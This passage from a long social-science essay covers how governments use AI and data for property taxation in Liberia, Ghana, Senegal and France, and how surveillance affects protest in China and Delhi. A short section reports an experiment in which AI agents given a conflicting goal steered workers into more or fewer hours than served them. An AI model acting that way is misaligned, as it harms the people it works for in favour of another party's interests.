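Officials also have reasons to distort what they report. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, local officials may suppress alerts and leave out incidents when their superiors demand stability, or exaggerate threats to look diligent when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance software may overstate its reliability. Leaders in the capital then see precise risk scores that rest on bad information, and may trust them more than they would a rumour.

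Passive sensing, recording what people do without asking them anything, avoids part of this problem. A shopkeeper may praise the government online while his phone shows that he spends his evenings at a dissident's flat. A ministry that can view street cameras directly doesn't have to wait for a local official to admit that a crowd has gathered.

But people can also falsify what they do. The shopkeeper can attend official rallies, or leave his phone at home when he visits the dissident. Even if he carries it, its location does not reveal whether the two men are planning protests or playing chess. Local officials still buy much of the equipment, choose its settings and decide how to respond. They can also change records that look automatic, as they did with the Henan health codes.

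Unmasking pseudonymous accounts could give a government more honest opinions, because people write more freely when they think nobody can identify them. This would work only until people learned about the unmasking. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that governments gain by exaggerating what AI can see, since people who think they might be watched censor themselves. A government therefore has to choose between hiding its abilities to collect candid posts and advertising them to frighten people.

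Fear distorts information about property less than information about opinions. A field of wheat looks the same in a satellite image whatever its owner thinks of the government, although the owner may still hide part of the harvest.

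## Taxing people without their help

Buildings are even harder to hide than wheat, so property tax is a good test of how much a government can raise without its taxpayers' cooperation. An official can photograph a house from the street or the air whether or not the owner has declared it. But to raise any money, the government has to find the building and its owner, value the building, and collect the tax. Researchers often treat all these tasks as "enforcement", although a tax office can do one well and another badly, so Okunogbe (2021) separates them in *Becoming Legible to the State*.

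The best experiments come from African cities whose tax offices began with very little information. A new map or database probably matters more there than it would in Denmark, where employers and banks already report most income.

### Finding buildings and owners

In 2018, Greater Monrovia, Liberia's largest urban area, had more than a million residents but fewer than 7,000 properties on its tax register, about 5% of those that owed tax. Some entries gave an address as vague as "18th Street". *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) reports similar problems in Ghana, based on a 2017 survey of all 216 districts. Only about a quarter of properties in the average district had an official address, and local governments delivered 43% of their property tax bills.

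Dzansi and colleagues then ran an experiment with 56 tax collectors in Madina, a municipality in Greater Accra. Each collector had about 135 paper bills and six weeks to deliver them and collect as much money as possible. A randomly chosen half also received a tablet that guided them to the right door, using a map of every property based on aerial photographs and registry maps. The tablets ran ordinary mapping software, with no machine inference.

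Collectors with tablets delivered 27% more bills than those without and brought in 103% more money, about $270 each compared with $130. The sums and the number of collectors are small, but an earlier pilot produced similar results.

Revenue rose much more than deliveries because collectors with tablets used the time they saved to go back to households and find out which ones could pay. Without a tablet, a collector needed about an hour and a half per bill and spent 19.5 hours a week in the field, so delivering all 135 bills would have taken more than ten weeks. The people who paid collectors with tablets had higher incomes and more ready money than neighbours who did not pay. There was no such difference among households visited by the other collectors.

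They could not have learned this from the map or the bills, since the amount on a tax bill explained only about 1% of the variation in household income.

France has gone further in finding taxable things from the air. Since 2021, its tax authority, the DGFiP, has used software to find swimming pools in public aerial photographs and compare them with its records, because a pool adds to the owner's property tax. The DGFiP says a trial in nine French departments led it to tax more than 20,000 undeclared pools. They brought in €10 million, according to The Connexion's *French property tax fraud*, or about €500 each. The DGFiP later counted 122,500 detected pools that it would tax from 2024. At €500 each, they would raise about €61 million, less than 0.01% of what the authority collects in a year.

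The error rate is in dispute. The DGFiP says that over 94% of owners in the trial confirmed its findings. A tax officials' union, cited in ActuIA's *AI and tax fraud*, says that three or four detections in ten were mistakes during the test phase. Both could be right, because an official checks each detection before the authority writes to the owner. The union may be counting all the software's mistakes, and the DGFiP only those that officials missed. If 35% of detections were wrong, officials would have rejected about 11,000 false pools to find 20,000 real ones.

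This work fell partly on the surveyors who maintain the land register. Their numbers shrank from 1,156 in 2015 to 816 in 2025, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. France's national audit office has also called the system "unequal" because the authority does not apply it in the same way across the country (The Connexion's *France's way of tracking undeclared pools is unfair, says report*). Owners in some areas may therefore still be more likely than others to get away with an undeclared pool.

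### Putting a value on a building

Senegal taxes buildings at 8.6% of their annual rental value, though owner-occupiers pay a lower rate on part of that value. Most rental agreements in the capital, Dakar, are informal, so officials used to estimate the rent on the doorstep by asking the occupants or using their own judgement.

Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, compared this method with a formula during the city's first digital property census. They randomly split 94 neighbourhoods, with about 41,600 plots, in half. In one half, officials set the values as before. In the other, officials recorded 18 features visible from outside, such as the state of the fence, and a statistical model combined these with satellite measurements to predict the rent. Knebelmann and colleagues also tested a simpler formula that used only location, built area and number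 of floors, with no input from the officials.

The researchers compared all three methods with licensed professionals' valuations of 2,289 of the properties. The formula that used officials' entries cut the average error by 45%, and the simpler one cut it by 56%. The simpler formula did better because officials often recorded the features wrongly. Both formulas were trained on professional valuations, so some agreement was to be expected, but the results held for properties kept out of the training data. Somebody still has to count the floors for the simpler formula, although satellites can now measure a building's height.

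The table shows the typical tax bill under each method, as a share of the property's annual rental value.

| How officials arrived at the value | Cheapest fifth of properties | Most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Professional valuation, as the law intends | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Official's own judgement | 3.8% | 1.7% |
| Formula with officials' entries | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Formula with location, area and floors | 5.4% | 6.6% |

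When officials used their own judgement, owners of the most expensive properties were billed about a fifth of what the law required. Knebelmann and colleagues found little sign that bribery was the reason. Officials undervalued expensive properties about as much when they had not met the owner as when they had. The researchers also showed officials a photograph of an expensive building, when nobody could have bribed them, and on average they valued it at 31% of its market value. Few officials had much experience of such homes, and those who rented paid an average rent in the bottom 5% of the city's market.

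These owners therefore kept an information rent without doing much to protect it. The rich subjects of early modern princes pleaded poverty and kept assessors away, but in Dakar an official could stand in front of an expensive house and still not know its value.

The formulas instead overvalued the cheapest properties. Officials valued these relatively accurately, particularly when they had met the owner, so for modest homes a conversation still produced information that the satellite image lacked. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overcharging poorer owners could keep using officials for the cheapest fifth. But it would have to predict which properties those are, and would miss 17% of them. Officials in every neighbourhood also still had to ask occupants for the owner's name, because satellite images do not show it.

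### Getting the money

Okunogbe uses a simple model to explain why a tax office that has found a building may still receive nothing. Suppose an owner owes a tax T and would face a penalty A for not paying. He believes that the tax office knows he has not paid with probability p, and that it would then enforce the law with probability q. He does better to pay if

p · q · (T + A) > T

In Liberia, a year's delay adds a penalty of up to 25% and interest averaging 15%, so T + A is about 1.4 times the tax. Even an owner who is certain that the tax office knows about him (p = 1) has a financial reason to pay only if he thinks the chance of enforcement is above 1/1.4, or 71%. If he thinks that chance is zero, better information at the tax office gives him no financial reason to pay.

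Okunogbe tested this with 464 owners in Monrovia who had never paid property tax. Enumerators had gone door to door, recording and photographing their buildings. Some owners then received a letter addressed "Dear Property Owners", and 2.2% of them paid. Others received a letter with their name, a photograph of their property and the legal penalties, and 9.7% paid. Letters with only the name and photograph, or only the penalties, had no detectable effect. The groups had roughly a hundred owners each, so the difference is fewer than ten people. In a revised version of the study, Okunogbe (2025) puts the higher payment rate at just over 8%, and finds that the added revenue covered the cost of the letters within a year and that the letters still had an effect in the fourth year.

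A second experiment involved owners who had paid before and then stopped. All received a message with their name, a photograph and the list of penalties, and half were also told that their property was in the next batch for enforcement. This raised the share who paid from 21% to 28%. Owners learned from the added sentence that the government was more likely to act, but nothing more about what it knew.

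In Dakar, tax assessment improved much more than collection. The simpler formula raised the total amount assessed by 68% compared with officials' judgement, but payments rose by only 15%, so the share of assessed tax that owners paid fell by almost a third. Owners of the most expensive fifth of properties paid an average of 0.50% of rental value when the formula set their bills, compared with 0.21% when officials did. Even with the formula, they paid less than 6% of what the law required.

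The obstacles to collection differ from place to place, and several have little to do with information:

- **Courts and appeals.** Only 22% of Ghana's local governments had taken any tax defaulter to court in the previous year, and officials blamed legal obstacles and political costs. In Liberia, the tax authority needs a court ruling before it can close or seize a property. Okunogbe also cites research from Pakistan, where the government immediately recovered less than 2% of the unpaid tax that auditors found. The rest went into a long appeals process.
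- **Cash and bribes.** In the average Ghanaian district, owners handed about 72% of property tax payments to collectors in cash. Households visited by collectors with tablets reported more bribes, and the increase was concentrated among poorer households. Richer households paid a larger share of the tax they owed, while the poorest quarter paid no more tax than before.
- **Inability to pay.** An average residential tax bill in Liberia is $70 a year, in a country where monthly GDP per person is $96. A newly registered owner usually also gets bills for the previous four years, so the first demand can reach $350, although the tax office offers payment plans.

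Better valuation did not provoke much opposition in Dakar. In a survey of almost 4,000 owners, about half preferred the formula for the region, and 44.5% preferred it for their own property. Owners of expensive buildings liked it most, although they had the most to lose. The survey also asked owners whether they would pay a hypothetical bill. Telling them that the formula treats similar houses alike made those with a formula-based bill about 3 percentage points more willing to pay than those with an official's valuation. Halving the bill raised willingness by about 10 points. Fairness affected willingness to pay, as Levi's idea of quasi-voluntary compliance would suggest, but less than the size of the bill did.

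Local people can still have an advantage over a distant tax office. In the Congolese city of Kananga, city chiefs collected more tax than state agents because they knew more about potential taxpayers, according to VoxDev's *Tax capacity*. A government that wants this knowledge still has to work through the chiefs.

### What France's audit figures leave out

Richer countries mostly use AI to decide whom to audit. In France, AI and data mining guided more than 52% of business audits in 2025, according to *Local taxation*, a summary of the tax authority's results by the consultancy GAC Group. This percentage measures how often officials used the tools, not how much tax they would have recovered without them.

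The yield from French audits suggests caution. *La lutte contre la fraude fiscale*, a 2025 report on tax fraud by the national audit office, the Cour des comptes, found that the tax that auditors reclaimed or refused to refund rose by 8% between 2015 and 2024, from €16.1 billion to €17.4 billion, while the tax authority's total receipts rose by 44%. Matching large sets of records accounted for 44% of tax checks but less than 14% of the duties and penalties assessed, according to finance committee minutes from the Assemblée nationale. A broader total that includes penalties rose from about €20 billion to €25.5 billion in 2025, but €4.85 billion of it came from a single company's VAT refund claims.

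These figures do not show that the tools failed. The tax authority cut its audit staff over the same period, so software may have kept yields from falling. Good detection can also reduce what auditors find, because people who expect to be caught declare more. To tell these possibilities apart, the government would need an estimate of the tax gap, the difference between tax owed and tax paid. France has none, and only 30% of the 58 tax administrations in an international comparison publish one regularly. The Cour des comptes concludes that nobody can rigorously assess how well the French tools work.

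In an experiment in Senegal, inspectors chose half of the country's annual tax audits and a risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports that the algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion and that inspectors were less likely to carry them out. The same tax administration did better with a formula when valuing houses but worse with one when choosing audits. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that the property formula was built from 4,916 professional valuations, whereas nobody had a record of true evasion to build the audit tool from. The audit inspectors were also highly skilled, unlike the temporary staff who valued houses.

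### When an AI agent chooses the hours

AI could also leave governments knowing less about how taxes affect people. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) considers workers who let an AI agent choose their shifts or hours. The tax office can see exactly what each worker earns, but not the rule by which the agent chose those earnings. That rule might reflect the worker's wishes, a misunderstanding of them, or the interests of the platform that supplies the agent.

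This matters because economists usually assume that people choose their own hours. Someone who does so works until another hour is no longer worth the effort, so she is nearly indifferent about the last hour. If a small tax rise leads her to work slightly less, the change in hours barely affects her welfare. Economists can therefore judge a small reform mainly by the money it takes from people and the revenue it raises.

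An agent may make its user work too much or too little. Suppose two drivers each earn $1,000 a week, and their last hour pays $20, or $15 after tax. The first driver's agent overworks her, and she would want at least $22 after tax for that hour. The second driver's agent gives her too little work, and she would do the hour for as little as $10 after tax. A tax rise leads both agents to cut that hour, so each driver loses $15. The first is $7 better off without the hour, and the second is $5 worse off. The tax office sees both incomes fall from $1,000 to $980.

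Zhang and colleagues call income "welfare-opaque" when two cases look the same to the government but affect people's welfare differently. The execution wedge is their term for the gap between what the last hour of work is worth to the worker and what she gives up to work it. In their model, a higher tax rate does some extra good where agents overwork people and some extra harm where agents give them too little work. A government that could observe the wedge, or at least put bounds on its size, could again estimate the effect of a small reform.

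To test whether agents differ in this way, they gave five AI models invented workers and a menu of working hours, and collected 4,500 responses. When instructed only to serve the worker, the models always chose the option with the highest score for the worker. When the instructions added a conflicting goal, Claude mostly kept to that option, GLM mostly chose less work, GPT-mini mostly chose more, and Qwen sometimes chose less and sometimes more. The experiment shows that agents can behave differently, but because no real workers took part, it doesn't show how many people's incomes they distort.

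This kind of opacity does not create an information rent, because the government can still tax every dollar the drivers earn. But the government loses a way of learning from people's behaviour whether a tax hurts them. The drivers also have little to bargain with, since the company that runs the agent may hold the missing information. Income would become harder to tax only if agents hid or rearranged it, as the AI accountants do in the Foundation for American Innovation's scenario.

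### Whose information rent has shrunk

Owners of expensive buildings in Dakar most clearly lost information rent. Their typical bill rose from 1.7% to 6.6% of rental value, which closed about 70% of the gap between what officials had been charging them and what the law required. French owners of undeclared pools lost much less, about €500 each in the trial. In both cases the asset was visible from above and could not be moved, and its owner had been paying too little because officials had missed it or misjudged its value.

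The evidence that states can tax people without their help is much weaker for income that leaves no trace in a photograph or a bank record. Tax collectors in Ghana learned who had money by visiting people, and tax inspectors in Senegal were better than an algorithm at finding evasion. A Danish builder paid in cash probably still keeps most of his information rent, the benefit he gets from knowing more about his income than the tax authority does.

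Dakar's tax office now has a fair idea of what richer owners owe, so most of the money they still keep comes from weak enforcement rather than information rent.

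## Whether surveillance reduces protest

A tax office can know what every house is worth without knowing which owners will join a demonstration. If surveillance helps a government prevent demonstrations, it lowers the revolt floor, so the government can take more from people or provide less for them even if it learns nothing new about their incomes.

Surveillance could reduce protest in two ways. Suppose a trade union is planning a march. Members may stay at home because they fear that the police will use cameras along the route to identify them. This is deterrence, and it works only if people know or suspect that the police are watching. Alternatively, the police may read the union's group chat and, the night before the march, detain the three people arranging it. This is preemption, and it can work even if nobody knows about the surveillance. The number of protests falls in both cases,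 so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

The most detailed evidence on AI and protest comes from China, where Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied police purchases of face recognition. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events that software extracts from news reports worldwide. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands, such as calls for aid or policy changes, and threats, such as to boycott. The researchers also searched 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found about 28,000 that police and other security bodies had awarded to face recognition companies. In one, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

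Comparing unrest in places with and without face recognition would be misleading, because police buy more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government above a county) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. The prefectures with the most face recognition could therefore also have the most unrest, even if the technology reduced it.

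Beraja and colleagues got around this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people take to the streets but does not depend on police contracts. They started with 18 measures, including thunder, rain, wind speed and visibility. A statistical procedure then selected the combinations that best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. The researchers asked whether favourable weather led to less unrest where police had already bought more face recognition. In simplified form, they estimated

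unrest = β₁·A + β₂·W + β₃·(W × A) + other factors

Here W is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and A is the stock of face recognition contracts the police had built up by the previous quarter. All three quantities are in standard deviations. If β₃ is negative, favourable weather leads to less unrest where police have more face recognition.

The estimates were 0.92 for β₂ and −0.23 for β₃. A one-unit rise in W therefore raised unrest by 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock, and by 0.69, a quarter less, in one with a stock one standard deviation larger. With all the researchers' controls included, the margin of error for this reduction runs from almost nothing to about half.

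When police had bought both face recognition and high-resolution cameras, a one standard deviation increase in the combined stock cut the effect of favourable weather on protest by at least half. Cameras without face recognition made no detectable difference.

These results show how strongly unrest responds to a trigger, not the overall level of unrest. In average weather, a larger stock of face recognition was associated with almost no difference in unrest (β₁ was −0.008). But police buy more where they expect trouble, which could hide a real reduction, so the overall effect remains uncertain.

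Another possible explanation is that well-run local governments both adopt new technology and give people less reason to protest. To check this, Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals, schools and public banks. This technology reduced the effect of favourable weather by only about 5%, which could easily be chance. The main result also held when they controlled for the number of police officers each prefecture had hired. These checks make it unlikely that good administration explains the result, but they cannot rule out that police who bought face recognition were also improving in other ways, such as by recruiting more informers.

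Beraja and colleagues do not think AI is the main source of China's political stability. The political scientist Minxin Pei takes a similar view of surveillance technology in general. In an interview about his book *The Sentinel State* (Cheung, 2024, *Minxin Pei*), Pei argues that China's real advantage lies in its networks of informers and state workers.

The contracts in the data also end in 2019, before Chinese police could search footage by typing a description or use language models to sift reports. The study therefore measures the effect of police facial recognition, and newer tools could have a larger effect.

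Unrest also helped improve the technology. Companies that won a police contract in a prefecture with a lot of recent unrest had produced about 49% more software products two years later, including products for commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Local protests in China may therefore have helped fund tools that police in other countries later bought.

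### Cameras without face recognition

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper presented at the American Sociological Association's August 2026 meeting, also separates cameras from face recognition. It uses computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 places in China, and compares the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests.

Cities with more cameras did not reliably have fewer protests. Cameras did reduce protest in the most closely watched places, but only within about 200 metres. Some of these protests appear to have moved 200 to 400 metres away, and beyond that the cameras made no difference. Cameras outside a ministry might therefore clear the square in front of it while people gather two streets away. That may still help the government, because officials and journalists are less likely to notice a crowd there.

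Cities whose governments had bought more face recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. This matches the earlier finding that face recognition and cameras work better together, but the new result is an association and may partly reflect other differences between cities.

The paper attributes the city-wide decline to preemption, because face recognition lets police identify organisers before a protest grows. But its data cover cameras, purchases and protests, not what the police did after identifying someone. Face recognition could also reduce protest through deterrence, if people are more afraid of a camera that can identify them than of one that only films them.

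Xu's study of about 3,000 Chinese counties is better evidence of preemption because it includes arrests. The average county arrested 0.13 political activists a year between 2006 and 2017. Counties with the new street camera systems arrested about 0.1 more, nearly doubling the number of arrests. Of the 4,531 detentions in the data, 82% were for political offences such as association, speech and spreading information, activities that people usually need to engage in before they can protest together.

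An official in Sichuan province told Xu that when a petitioner on the police's list booked a bus, train or plane ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The system needed a list of names and access to ticket sales, but it did not have to predict what an unknown person might do.

By 2017, arrests were again similar in counties with and without the camera systems. Xu suggests that police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that dissidents had learned to hide. Both explanations fit the data, but they have opposite implications for whether surveillance was still working.

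### Why people stay at home

Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, tested whether surveillance deters protest with 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019. The students read about a university that had moved people from a new dormitory to a run-down one and refused to refund the difference in rent. Students there were considering petitioning the Ministry of Education, and those who took part risked interrogation and a mark on their record.

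Xu then randomly divided the students into three groups. One read that the university was using informers, another that it was monitoring students digitally, and the third that it did not know who was taking part. The table shows how the first two groups' answers changed compared with the third's.

| Question | Informers | Digital surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to file a complaint (1 to 4, average 2.3) | No clear change | −0.28 |
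| Expected share of other students taking part (average 43.7%) | −17.9 points | −15.8 points |
| Trust in fellow students (0 to 10, average 6.1) | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0 to 10, average 5.2) | −1.4 | No clear change |

Digital surveillance made students less willing to complain, mainly because they expected fewer others to join them. For example, a student in a hall of 200 residents might sign a complaint only if she expects at least 70 others to sign. She will sign if she expects 87 others to, but not if surveillance lowers that number to 56, even though she is just as angry about her room. Other students who were counting on her may then decide not to sign either.

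Informers did much more damage to trust and to the university's standing than digital surveillance did. Xu argues that people react strongly to the idea of a friend or neighbour spying on them because it is a betrayal, which surveillance by software is not. At its peak, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had more than 90,000 employees and nearly 170,000 informers, and people knew that a colleague might be an informer. If digital surveillance deters people without making them as angry, a government can expand it with less risk of the protests that secret police officers provoked in communist Poland.

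The experiment has limits. Complaining about housing is much less dangerous than protesting against the Communist Party, and the students only imagined what they would do. The complaint was also online, which may explain why digital surveillance had a clearer effect than informers.

Xu found similar signs of deterrence after explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015. Online surveillance and censorship increased about tenfold immediately afterwards, while a national survey was under way. People interviewed just after the explosions were less confident that they could speak freely or petition the government than people interviewed just before. The disaster itself could have shaken people's confidence, but they felt less secure in provinces with more extensive surveillance systems, which suggests that surveillance played a part.

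Deterrence depends on people knowing about surveillance. Guo and Kostka note in *Knowing Is Disturbing* that authoritarian governments largely conceal digital control from the public and use propaganda to make it seem normal. This concealment is better suited to preempting protest than to deterring it.

### Delhi in 2026

Two waves of protest in Delhi allow a comparison of deterrence and preemption outside China. In May, the authorities voided the results of the national medical school entrance exam because the paper had probably leaked. About 2.2 million students had competed for 130,000 places. The Cockroach Janta Party, which had started as an online joke about the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, led protests demanding the education minister's resignation. Tens of thousands of students joined them in June at Jantar Mantar, the city's best-known protest site.

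Police watched the protesters openly. *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* (Inzamam and Kar, 2026) describes a surveillance tower in the middle of the site, drones overhead, photographers in the crowd and a van with eight cameras that compared faces with police databases. A 19-year-old student said he "always felt watched", but he kept coming back. Police also used tear gas and pellet guns, yet the protests went on for weeks.

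India's youth protests ended in July when the education minister resigned, a rare setback for Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to AsiaOne's *Modi faces challenge from activists over surveillance at India youth protest* (2026). Surveillance may have kept other students away, though nobody knows how many, but it did not deter enough of them to prevent the resignation.

Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* reports that police told India's Supreme Court they had used face recognition only to find people with criminal records, and had identified 2,873 of them at the protest site between July 20 and 26. But according to Sankpal's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw* (2026), 25 of the people the system flagged were in jail at the time. That is less than 1% of the total, but it counts only the errors that jail records could reveal. If one in ten people in the police database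 were in jail, and false matches were spread evenly across the database, these 25 would imply about 250 false matches in all.

India has no law governing police use of face recognition. A member of parliament asked the Supreme Court to stop police from using it at peaceful gatherings until there is one. According to The Pioneer's *Plea in SC against Delhi Police's facial recognition usage* (2026), the petition says police had not assessed the effects on privacy before using the system. In August, the court asked the government and the police to respond.

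Police acted much earlier before the next big demonstration, planned for October 10 to demand the resignation of the chief election commissioner. Sinha (2026), in *Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India’s Preemptive Policing Crackdown*, reports that police tracked at least 200 groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram and used them to compile lists of about 500 organisers and about 100 independent journalists. Officers telephoned people or visited their homes to warn them not to go. They arrested leaders before dawn, took activists off trains and met others at the airport. In all, police detained more than 5,000 people.

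After riots in Delhi in 2020, police used people's messages to reconstruct events and build criminal cases. In 2026 they used messages before anything had happened. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* describes this kind of preemption, although here the information came mainly from group chats rather than cameras.

Police do not seem to have targeted their detentions very precisely. They detained ten times as many people as they had listed as organisers, and most of those detained were just trying to reach the city. One reason may be that so many people could have led the protest. Even if police had caught 99% of the organisers on their list, five would have been free to lead whoever arrived, so police had to stop the crowd as well. They also closed train stations and deployed more than 35,000 security personnel, about seven for every person detained. Detaining so many ordinary protesters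 also risked provoking anger, which is one side of the calibration dilemma.

Some protest continued. A photograph from October 10 shows four policewomen carrying a protester away from a demonstration in New Delhi. But police had intercepted thousands of people before the demonstration was due to begin, which they had not managed to do in July.

The contrast between July and October suggests that preemption was more effective than visible surveillance, but the two protests also had different causes and partly different organisers. In October police also closed train stations, which would have kept people away even without a list of organisers. Sinha, a critic of the government's surveillance, wrote ten days after the demonstration and relied heavily on Indian news reports. Those reports document the detentions and home visits well, but it is much less clear how much police relied on software,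 rather than on officers reading chats, to choose whom to stop.

### What the counts miss

Studies of surveillance and protest depend on accurate records of protest. The GDELT database includes an event only if a news organisation reports it, and China controls its media. Suppose a city has 100 protests a year and newspapers report ten. If police then buy face recognition and local editors become more cautious, newspapers may report only seven. The data would show a 30% fall even if there were still 100 protests.

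Beraja and colleagues give several reasons to think censorship does not explain their result. Earlier research found that Chinese censors generally left reports of local unrest alone, and Radio Free Asia's counts were similar to GDELT's. The pattern was also much the same for protests, demands and threats, although censors probably treat them differently. These are good reasons, but 9,267 episodes of all kinds is far fewer than the 136,330 protests in the 2026 study. Even if the periods and definitions differ, news reports probably miss most Chinese protests.

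Police can also break up a gathering before any reporter hears about it. The data would then record no protest, even though people had overcome their fear and turned up. The difference matters to a ruler, because a government that can disperse crowds quickly still has many people willing to protest.

Both Chinese studies measure face recognition by purchases, but police may rarely use a system they buy. ChinaFile found around 2020 that China's surveillance tools were poorly coordinated. If many systems sat idle, the studies would understate what a working system can do. They could also overstate it, because some of the apparent effect could come from staffing changes. Beraja and colleagues found that in the year after buying the technology, police forces hired fewer people and gave a larger share of new recruits desk jobs.

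People may complain in other ways when protesting becomes more dangerous. In Xu's experiment, digital surveillance made students less willing to express discontent online but hardly changed what they would say in front of other students. This suggests surveillance can push complaints into private conversation, where police and researchers cannot easily count them.

Private discontent can suddenly become public again. Protests against pandemic restrictions broke out in China in 2022, even though it had the world's largest camera network. Radio Free Asia traces them to a man who unfurled a banner on a bridge. Police who watch group chats and known activists may not notice a man who plans alone, and a protest he inspires may have no organisers to arrest beforehand.

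### Contentment, concessions or fear

If surveillance does reduce protest, it might be because people are happier, because the government responds better to their complaints, or because they are afraid.

There is little sign that people under surveillance are happier. In the student experiment, neither kind of surveillance improved students' opinion of the university. In Xu's county study, welfare spending and several public services grew more slowly where police had the new surveillance systems. These counties ended up with 2.4% fewer hospital beds, for example, than they would otherwise have had.

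Better-aimed concessions are harder to rule out, because they could also slow the growth of public services. A government that reads people's messages could learn which village has a polluted well and fix it before anyone marches, and it might spend less overall because it would no longer have to please everyone to calm a few. But arrests of activists nearly doubled over the period when services were growing more slowly. The cut in welfare, education and farm spending was also about 60% larger than the rise in security spending, so counties were not simply moving money to the police. Xu concludes that they were replacing benefits with repression, but accepts that some individuals may have received more targeted help.

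The evidence for fear is the strongest, although most of it comes from surveys. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) describes an experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan in November 2023, which found that the perception of surveillance discouraged them from expressing political views. Respondents' wages, rents and opinions of the government do not change during a short survey, so if those who are thinking about surveillance say less than others, they are probably holding back.

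People's fear of surveillance may also fade. *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* (2026), a study of everyday rule-following in China, found that the effect of surveillance weakened as people got used to it. If the same is true of protest, deterrence would weaken over time but preemption would not, because arresting organisers stops them whether or not they are afraid.

Preemption also removes a source of leverage that does not depend on secrets. The students in Delhi had no information to trade, since the government knew about the leaked exam and police were filming their faces. The students forced a minister out because a large crowd kept coming back for weeks. In October, police tried to stop the crowd from forming, and nobody knows how many people would have come.

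## Whether surveillance keeps regimes in power

A government that can stop every protest may still lose power. It may fall to a military coup, lose a war or an election, or run out of money to pay the police. Surveillance of ordinary citizens does little to prevent most of these, so a government that faces fewer protests does not necessarily stay in power longer.

Rulers have often faced a greater threat from colleagues than from popular uprisings. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites a count of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, of whom coups removed 205. But a regime, which political scientists define as the group that holds power and its rules for choosing leaders, can outlast its ruler, since an officer who overthrows a president may keep both.

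Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) report in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that coups ended about a third of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9%, while protests and elections ended 23% each. Some of those elections took place amid mass protests, so protests have become the main danger to autocrats, which gives them a good reason to buy surveillance tools. But most regimes that fell in the later period still fell in ways other than protest.

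### Do regimes with more digital control last longer?

Frantz and colleagues tested whether autocracies that used more digital repression were less likely to fall. Their index combines experts' ratings of how far each government monitored, censored and shut down social media, filtered and shut down the internet, and set up its own social media. It does not cover street cameras or face recognition. Between 2001 and 2017, 41 regimes fell for reasons other than foreign invasion, and an average autocracy had a 3.7% chance of falling in any year.

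A regime that scored one unit higher on the index, slightly more than a standard deviation, had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. Over ten years, that would cut the risk from about 31% to 22%.

Regimes that are already durable may be the ones that buy more technology. Frantz and colleagues adjusted for national income, the government's technical capacity, how active citizens were online, how long the regime had lasted, and whether a military officer or an established party led it. They could not adjust for everything that makes a regime durable, such as the loyalty of its army.

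The researchers therefore also compared each regime with itself over time. Suppose an oil-rich monarchy always scores 2 on the index, a poor republic always scores 0, and only the republic falls. Comparing the two would make it look as if digital repression had saved the monarchy, even if oil money had. Comparing each regime with itself removes lasting differences like these and tests whether a regime became safer when its own score rose. The estimated effect was close to zero and statistically insignificant. The original 1.3-point difference also lost statistical significance when the researchers used two other common methods.

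The size of that difference is another reason for doubt. Within a regime, a one-unit rise in the index lowered the chance of any protest in a given year by about 5 points from 58%, roughly a tenth. Protests ended 23% of the regimes that fell, or about 0.9 points of the 3.7% yearly risk. If the protests that topple regimes became a tenth rarer, that risk would fall by only about 0.1 points. Even preventing all of them would lower it by less than 1.3 points. Digital repression may prevent large protests more effectively than small ones, or help rulers win elections and stop coups, but much of the gap probably reflects other strengths of the regimes that use it most.

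Digital repression may still help regimes survive, despite the result close to zero. Forty-one collapses are few for a test of this kind, and rulers may tighten control when they are already in danger. Economists who study the trade in surveillance AI, writing in the Taipei Times (2024), describe autocracies importing the technology during unrest while also weakening elections and buying military equipment. As with Chinese police purchases, this timing could hide any protection the technology gave. The economists attribute both the imports and the weaker institutions to a regime's pursuit of control, and do not claim that AI weakened the institutions. They also found suggestive evidence that autocracies and weak democracies that imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest were less likely to become mature democracies.

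*Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (Yoo and Moon, 2025) looks at rulers' rivals within the elite. It examined 81 autocracies between 2000 and 2014 and found that leaders who used online disinformation tended to stay in power longer. This finding is more about propaganda than surveillance, and leaders who are already secure may find it easier to run propaganda campaigns. The study's data, like those of Frantz and colleagues, end before police could use language models to search messages or footage.

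### What the Stasi knew in 1989

East Germany is a useful test because its secret police, the Stasi, watched people extremely closely without AI. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright's *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* cites estimates of 500,000 to two million informants in a population of about 16 million. Even by Xu's much lower count, about one person in 60 worked for the Stasi as an employee or informant.

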